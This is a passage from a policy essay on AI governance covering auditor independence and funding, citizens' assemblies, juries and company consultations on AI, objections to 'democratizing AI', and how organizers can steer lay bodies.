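METR can reasonably reply that it was investigating, not selling a certificate, that it couldn't have read so many long transcripts without the models, and that its report was unflattering to OpenAI. The free access doesn't show that METR softened anything. But a company that supplies an investigator's tools can make the next investigation less thorough by supplying less.

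California's AB 1405, which Newsom signed along with SB 813, is a partial remedy. It creates a public register of AI auditors. According to CalMatters, it also bars auditors from negotiating for a job with a company while auditing it, and from auditing companies in which they have an interest that would compromise their independence. These rules address personal conflicts of interest but still let developers choose their auditors.

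Anthropic proposed a broader solution in a June 2026 policy framework, which the Assembly committee's analysis quotes. The company said that evaluators should have no financial interest in the developer and should be mostly free to publish their criticisms. It also suggested that governments fund evaluators directly or arrange a shared pool of money, so that no evaluator depends on a single developer.

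There is good evidence from pollution auditing that changes like these can work. In *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013), Esther Duflo and colleagues studied 473 industrial plants in the Indian state of Gujarat. Some plants continued to choose and pay their own auditors. For the others, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund and rechecked some of their measurements. Auditors in the new system were 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant met the pollution limit, and the plants they audited polluted less.

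The experiment changed several things at once, so it can't show how much of the improvement came from the funding. Chimney smoke is also easier to recheck than an AI model's tendency to deceive, because a second measurement of the smoke gives a fairly clear answer. A state could still copy the basic design by charging every developer a fee, assigning verifiers by lot, and paying a second team to repeat some of the tests.

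The shortage of qualified verifiers is a more immediate obstacle. Fathom estimated in 2025 that only a handful of organizations had the necessary expertise, and California business groups have described the AI auditing industry as "virtually non-existent." If a lottery draws from only four or five verifiers, it will repeatedly assign the same ones to the same developers. Legislators who want random assignment to work may first have to pay to train more verifiers.

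## Citizens' assemblies, juries and public input on AI

Ordinary people help judge whether a developer took enough care and how much risk is acceptable, unless a law lets an evaluator's certificate settle the matter. They may serve on a jury or in a citizens' assembly, respond to an AI company's consultation, or elect the legislators who write the rules. A company has to obey a jury's verdict but can ignore the responses to its consultation.

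### Four kinds of lay body

| Body | How people become members | What they hear | Does their answer bind? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trial jury | Random summons, after which the judge and lawyers remove some people | Evidence from opposing sides, after a judge has screened it | Yes, unless a judge sets the verdict aside |
| Citizens' assembly | Lottery, usually among volunteers | Speakers and briefing papers, mostly of the organizer's choosing | Rarely |
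| Company consultation | The company or a contractor recruits them | Whatever the company asks them to consider | No |
| Legislature | Election | Hearings, staff, lobbyists and voters | Yes, within constitutional limits |

Courts can compel people to serve on a jury, while assemblies rely on people who are willing to come. But assemblies are larger, and their organizers can adjust the lottery so that members resemble the population. If a group makes up 5% of the population, a simple random draw of 12 people has a 54% chance (0.95^12) of including nobody from it, compared with 13% for a draw of 40.

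Legislators usually know less about a particular dispute than jurors who have listened to weeks of testimony. But they can write a single rule that applies to every developer and change it later, and voters can remove them if they do this badly.

### Measuring how much power a process transfers

Companies often describe a consultation as democratic without making clear who will take the final decision. In *Democratic AI is Possible*, Ovadya, Redman and colleagues (2025) propose a scale, the Democracy Levels, to measure how much decision-making power an organization has handed over. Their example is a set of rules on how far an AI system may go in persuading people.

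| Level | What happens to the rules on persuasion |
|---|---|
| L0 | The company writes them alone |
| L1 | A public process makes recommendations, and the company decides what to do with them |
| L2 | The public process writes the rules, which take effect unless the company changes or vetoes them by a procedure it fixed in advance |
| L3 | The company must adopt the rules if they are feasible |
| L4 | A binding process also starts automatically when a set condition is met, such as a plan to deploy a new model |
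| L5 | Democratic bodies also decide when and how such processes run |

A company can be at different levels for different decisions. Meta's Oversight Board, for example, makes binding rulings on individual posts, which Ovadya and colleagues place at L4, but its broader policy opinions are only advice, at L1. The levels measure power and not quality, so the board can reach L4 even though Meta did not design it to represent the public. Ovadya and colleagues assess quality separately, including whether members are representative and well informed, and they warn against binding an organization to the results of a poor process.

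A civil jury trial comes close to L4, although the scale was not designed for courts. An injured person can sue a company without its consent, and the verdict binds the company. Nearly every public exercise on AI so far has been at L1.

If the sponsor can ignore the answers, an assembly whose members choose their own topics and a survey about examples the company wrote are both at L1. For bodies that only advise, who chose the question matters at least as much as the level.

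### What sponsors asked the public, and what they did with the answers

In 2019 Britain's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office, worked with the Alan Turing Institute and others to hold two citizens' juries, in Coventry and Manchester. Each jury was a small advisory assembly of 18 members that met for five days. The members compared imaginary AI systems in which greater accuracy came with less explanation of each decision. For diagnosing strokes and matching donated kidneys to patients, they favored accuracy. For shortlisting job applicants and sending minor offenders to rehabilitation, they valued explanations at least as much as accuracy. The regulator and the institute drew on the results in their 2020 guidance on explaining AI decisions.

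In 2023, Anthropic's Collective Constitutional AI project asked about 1,000 Americans to help write principles for a chatbot. Participants proposed statements online and voted on each other's, casting more than 38,000 votes. Anthropic merged duplicates, slightly reworded the popular statements and trained a research model on them. That model showed less social bias on one benchmark than a model trained on the company's own principles, and did about as well on language and mathematics tests.

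Hélène Landemore, a Yale political theorist who helps design citizens' assemblies, takes this as evidence that public input can make a model better in her August 2026 essay *How To Give Everyday People A Say In AI Governance*. The result is encouraging, but it comes from a comparison of two models, and bias is only one part of good behavior. Anthropic later used one of the public's principles in training a model it released. A small internal team wrote the new constitution that the company published for its model Claude in January 2026, with advice from outside experts and from Claude itself. According to Landemore, the public had no part in it.

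OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) describes a similar effort to compare public opinion with the Model Spec, the company's document on how its models should behave. About 1,000 people in 19 countries each reviewed 5 to 20 prompts on subjects where the right response is debatable. For each prompt, they ranked four possible answers and explained their choices. OpenAI then had an AI model rank the same answers according to the Model Spec, and people agreed with the model's rankings about 80% of the time.

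That figure may overstate how closely the Model Spec matches participants' views. OpenAI acknowledges that it had earlier trained the ranking model on human preference data, which could partly explain why the model agreed with participants. Most disagreements concerned political content, sexual or graphic material, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

OpenAI adopted some of the changes that participants' answers suggested and postponed or rejected others. According to LLMBase's *OpenAI Collective Alignment Model Spec Update* (2025), participants showed substantial support for letting models write more tailored political content. OpenAI refused because of the risk of large-scale political targeting. It also postponed allowing erotica for consenting adults, which participants had favored.

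Refusing the political content may well have been right, since people ranking single answers had no reason to think about the danger of millions of personalized messages. But they never got the chance to reconsider with that danger in mind, and OpenAI did not ask them whether its final changes reflected what they meant.

Meta has run larger exercises with Stanford's Deliberative Democracy Lab. A 2022 forum on bullying in virtual reality drew nearly 6,500 people from 32 countries, and 1,545 took part in the first forum on generative AI, according to the *Science and Technology* page of CDDRL, the Stanford center that houses the lab. The forums use Deliberative Polling, in which people answer a questionnaire, read briefing papers, talk in small groups, question experts and then answer the questionnaire again. The change in their answers gives an idea of what the public might think if it had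 time to study the subject.

In November 2025 Cohere, Oracle, PayPal, DoorDash and Microsoft joined Meta in a forum on AI agents with 503 people from the United States and India. Participants liked agents for low-risk tasks and were wary of using them for medical or financial ones. They were more open to these uses if the agent needed the user's approval before completing an action. They also wanted agents to ask users about cultural norms rather than guess.

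The Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *People Shaping AI* quotes executives who welcomed the findings, but it mentions no product or policy that a company changed because of them. Cohere's chief AI officer, for instance, said the results underscored the importance of things the company already focused on. Companies can learn a lot from this kind of forum about what their customers will accept, whether or not the forum limits what the companies do.

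### The Swiss assembly and proposals for others

EPFL, the federal technical university in Lausanne, organized the best-documented recent assembly. EPFL AI Center's *Citizens' Assembly on artificial intelligence* (2026) reports that 40 residents of French-speaking Switzerland met for four days in November 2025. The organizers wrote to 7,000 randomly selected people, of whom 734 answered a survey and 177 offered to attend. They then chose the members by a lottery weighted for age, sex, education and political views.

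Weighting the lottery corrected some of the imbalance among volunteers. University graduates were 44% of survey respondents, 49% of volunteers and about 38% of the final group. But only 2.5% of the people invited had volunteered, and the lottery could not correct for unmeasured traits, such as a strong interest in technology.

On the second day, members sorted their concerns into eight groups, and on the third they reduced these to five. They ended with 20 proposals, including a federal AI office, an independent body to audit ethical compliance, and a tax or levy on providers whose AI causes lasting job losses. No one has to act on the proposals, but EPFL published them and says it will explore how to bring them into future debates.

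In the autumn of 2026 the Brussels region convened a citizens' assembly of about 65 residents to advise its government on digital technology more generally (Hannaert, 2026, *FARI participe à la quatrième Assemblée citoyenne pour le climat de Bruxelles*). An Irish parliamentary committee has recommended an assembly on AI policy and ethics (Irish Legal News, *Call for citizens’ assembly on AI policy and ethics*). A report described in the University of Edinburgh's *Citizens’ assembly key to giving public a voice on AI* urges the British government to set up a permanent one.

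### What jurors decided in 2026

Juries have affected technology companies more than any of these exercises have. On March 25, 2026, jurors in Los Angeles found Meta and Google's YouTube responsible for harm to a 20-year-old woman who said she had become addicted to their apps as a child. The jurors had to decide whether each company was negligent in designing or operating its platform, and whether that negligence was a "substantial factor" in harming her. They deliberated for more than 40 hours over nine days, according to Fortune (2026).

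The jurors also found that the companies had acted with malice, so they could add punitive damages. They awarded $6 million in total, half of it punitive, and assigned 70% to Meta, according to Michigan Public's *Jury finds Meta and Google negligent in social media harms trial* (2026). A federal law generally protects platforms from liability for what their users post, so the case depended on how the companies had built the apps.

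Two days before the verdict, the jurors told Judge Carolyn Kuhl that they were having trouble reaching a decision about one of the companies. She referred them back to their instructions and suggested reading them aloud, according to Fox Business' *Jury finds Meta, Google liable in landmark social media addiction trial*.

A day before the Los Angeles verdict, a New Mexico jury found that Meta had misled users about the safety of its platforms and ordered it to pay $375 million in a case brought by the state's attorney general. California's attorney general has sued OpenAI, but a judge will probably decide that case, so whether citizens get to judge a company can depend on which state sues.

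No jury appears to have reached a verdict on harm from a chatbot by early December 2026. The Nation (2026) reports that Character.AI and its partner Google settled two suits over the deaths of teenagers who had used Character.AI's chatbots. The companies did not admit liability or disclose the terms. Tech Justice Law filed three more suits against OpenAI in October, one of them over the death of a 15-year-old. A settlement may be best for a grieving family, but it leaves other developers without a jury's view of what reasonable care requires.

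### Why lay people have a claim to decide

Lay judgment is valuable even when lay people aren't good at science. A surgeon knows better than her patient how often an operation goes wrong, but the patient decides whether to have it because the patient will live with the result. People exposed to a risk from AI have a similar claim to help decide how much risk is acceptable. They usually can't refuse the risk individually, so they have to decide together.

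Ovadya and colleagues identify three conditions that strengthen the case for opening a decision to the public: it harms or benefits outsiders, those people can't reasonably avoid the effects, and the effects are large enough to justify the trouble of a democratic process. OpenAI's July test of hacking agents fits these conditions well, since Hugging Face had no say in the test and could not opt out. The tone of a chatbot's jokes doesn't fit them well, because users who dislike it can change the settings or use another product.

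The analogy with surgery is imperfect because a surgical patient bears most of the risk and gets most of the benefit, while with AI, one person may lose a job to a system that finds a treatment for somebody else. Bearing a risk therefore gives people a right to take part in the decision but not a veto. Deciding who should take part is also hard when a model can affect people in every country.

In *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI* (2026), Landemore and Audrey Tang, Taiwan's cyber ambassador, propose a citizens' assembly that represents humanity's diversity and is independent of AI companies and national governments. They argue that outside evaluators can't reassure a rival company or government if AI companies both engage them and define the thresholds they use. This is a good reason not to let the companies set the thresholds. But nobody has tested whether China and the United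 States would trust an assembly more than each other's inspectors.

Another argument comes from negligence law, where reasonable care depends partly on what members of a community expect from each other. In *Sioux City & Pacific Railroad v. Stout* (1873), a six-year-old injured his foot playing on a turntable the railroad had left unlocked. Nobody disputed the main facts, but the Supreme Court still left the question of care to the jury, reasoning that "twelve men know more of the common affairs of life than does one man."

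Judges have sometimes tried to replace this judgment with fixed rules. In 1927 Justice Oliver Wendell Holmes wrote that a driver who can't see whether a train is coming must stop and, if necessary, get out and look. Seven years later the Supreme Court heard the case of a truck driver whose view had been blocked by parked boxcars. Justice Benjamin Cardozo pointed out that getting out might have been dangerous and would have been useless, because a train could arrive while the driver walked back to his truck. The Court limited Holmes's rule and sent the question back to a jury. A fixed standard for testing AI agents could go wrong in the same way if it required a precaution that made sense for last year's models but not current ones.

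But jurors in 1873 knew about trains and children. Few jurors today have experience isolating thousands of AI agents, and no community has settled expectations about it yet. Jurors do have expectations about related conduct, such as whether a company should look into a dozen complaints or stop a test after an alarm. They have a stronger claim to decide cases that depend on such conduct than cases that depend on a technical choice that even specialists found hard.

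*What an AI Citizens’ Assembly Should—and Should Not—Decide* (Xiyue, 2026) makes a similar distinction for assemblies, arguing that they are well suited to saying how much risk a society should bear and to reviewing afterward whether institutions acted legitimately, but poorly suited to diagnosing a technical incident, which takes speed and specialized knowledge and may involve dangerous information. Officials have to act at once in an emergency, but an assembly could set limits on their powers in advance. This division seems sensible, although an assembly reviewing how a company handled an incident would still need someone else to provide a reliable diagnosis of what happened.

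### Himmelreich's five objections

In *Against “Democratizing AI”* (2022), Johannes Himmelreich, a philosopher at Syracuse University, opposes involving more people more directly in more decisions about AI. He does not object to democratic control as such, and would prefer to make the government agencies that oversee technology more democratic.

He argues that calls for participation rest on weak grounds because most uses of AI don't need democratic approval to be legitimate. Much commercial software no more needs a public vote than a shop does to rearrange its shelves. The three conditions that Ovadya and colleagues propose are a good answer, since under them ordinary products don't need democratic approval, but some decisions do for reasons the conditions make clear.

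Himmelreich also considers participation redundant, because legislatures, regulators and courts already govern AI. Ovadya and colleagues reply that governments move slowly, that the technology crosses borders, and that developers have better access to the information needed for a decision. These points show that existing institutions leave gaps, but not that a company's own forum fills them.

Ireland's citizens' assembly is a better reply, because it supplemented parliament instead of competing with it. In 2017 the assembly recommended allowing abortion, an issue politicians had avoided for years. Parliament then called a referendum, and about two-thirds of voters approved the change in 2018.

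The objection that participation takes time and money is harder to answer. Himmelreich worries that spending them this way creates its own injustice. If participation is unpaid, for example, people with free time and confidence will have the most influence. Choosing members by lottery and paying them reduces this problem, and an assembly of 40 costs far less than involving everyone. Even so, the Swiss organizers had to write to 7,000 people to find 177 who could give up two weekends. Public bodies should therefore save assemblies for a few important decisions.

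He also objects that participation is morally myopic, meaning that people attend to the problems in front of them and miss others. In OpenAI's exercise, for example, participants judged each answer in isolation and did not have to weigh, say, freer rules on erotica against children's safety. But the procedure caused much of that, and a longer process could have asked them to consider the trade-off directly. Specialists also have blind spots, and *To democratize or not to democratize AI?* (2024) argues that communities can contribute local knowledge that makes AI systems less harmful, but cautions that it matters who participates and in which decisions.

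Himmelreich argues that participation is the wrong remedy for the injustices that lead people to demand it. A majority might approve a facial recognition system that works well for them but often misidentifies a minority. This objection is mostly right, because laws against discrimination protect a minority more reliably than a few seats in an assembly, although members of the minority may be the first to notice the problem.

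Zimmermann, Zeppa and colleagues (2025), in *Don’t Give Up on Democratizing AI for the Wrong Reasons*, reject eight common arguments against democratizing AI as misconceptions. They also observe that people still disagree about what "democratizing AI" means. This disagreement matters here because Himmelreich objects to broad and direct participation at every stage, from design to deployment. His objections are much weaker against a randomly selected body that advises a legislature on one important question.

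### How experts can steer a lay body before it meets

A lay body can deliberate carefully and still reach the conclusion its organizer wanted. The simplest way for an organizer to arrange this is to choose the question. Meta's *2025 Industry-Wide Forum on AI Agents* lists two guiding questions: how people should use AI agents, and where users see the most value in them. Participants could ask for safeguards, but neither question was about whether companies were releasing agents too soon.

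A question can also contain a disputed assumption. The 2019 British juries had to choose between accuracy and explanation. That same year, the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argued that this trade-off is a myth for many important decisions, because models that people can understand often perform just as well. Jurors who accepted the trade-off in the stroke and kidney cases may have given up explanations they could have had without losing accuracy.

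Even the order of the votes can decide the result. Suppose an assembly of 30 has to choose between releasing a model now, releasing it with restrictions, and delaying it. Its members fall into three equal groups:

- Ten prefer release, then restrictions, then delay.
- Ten prefer restrictions, then delay, then release.
- Ten prefer delay, then release, then restrictions, because they think restrictions would create a false sense of safety.

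By 20 votes to 10, the assembly prefers release to restrictions, restrictions to delay, and delay to release. If the organizer starts with a vote between release and restrictions, release wins and then loses to delay. Starting with restrictions against delay leads to release, and starting with delay against release leads to restrictions. The organizer can therefore choose any of the three results by choosing the order of the votes.

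The Marquis de Condorcet described such cycles in 1785. They seem less likely after a good discussion. In 2013 Christian List and colleagues found that people who took part in Deliberative Polls were more likely to see the options as lying along a single scale, which rules out cycles if everyone does it. An organizer can also have members rank all the options at once, which would at least expose a cycle.

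Witnesses and briefing papers give the organizer still more influence. In the Swiss assembly, Marcel Salathé, a professor at the center that organized the event, gave the main introduction to AI and spoke again at the hearings on the second day. One of the final proposals was for long-term funding for AI research, with EPFL named among the possible recipients. By the end, members viewed AI more favorably on average.

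None of this proves that anyone steered the members. In the survey beforehand, 57% of respondents had high trust in universities to develop AI responsibly, compared with 10% for technology companies, so the members might have wanted to fund research anyway. They rated EPFL's neutrality at 9.8 out of 11, but this is weak evidence of balance because people can't easily notice that a speaker is missing. Including a critic of publicly funded AI research would have been a better test.

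Hackenburg and colleagues found in *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (June 2026) that AI was more persuasive than debate champions, so an assembly briefed by an AI system could be steered more effectively than by any human speaker.

Several safeguards are available:

- Members can choose witnesses. In the consensus conferences that the Danish Board of Technology began holding in 1987, a lay panel wrote the main questions and had a say in which experts would answer them.
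- Opponents can check the briefing. For the 2025 forum on AI agents, academics and nonprofit groups, including the Center for Democracy and Technology, reviewed the papers for balance and accuracy.
- The organizer can give each side its own time, as a court does, and let a developer and its strongest critics pick their own speakers.
- Two assemblies can consider the same question with different witnesses. If they reach similar conclusions, the choice of witnesses probably didn't determine the result.

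Letting members call witnesses is probably the most useful of these, because they can then correct an omission the organizer didn't notice or didn't want to fix. They first have to know that something is missing, so it works best after they have heard from critics. Inviting a new expert also takes time, so it is practical for an assembly that meets over several months but hardly for one that lasts four days.

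Experts can also influence what happens to the recommendations afterward, when most assemblies have disbanded. A Knight First Amendment Institute essay on AI and democracy argues that researchers focus too much on such temporary groups and too little on lasting publics. A labor union or a political party can keep up pressure for years, which former assembly members rarely can.

France partly solved this problem by calling back the members of its Citizens' Convention for Climate to grade the government's response. President Emmanuel Macron had promised to pass on their proposals "without filter," but his government weakened or dropped many of them. When the members met again in 2021, they gave the response an average of 3.3 out of 10.
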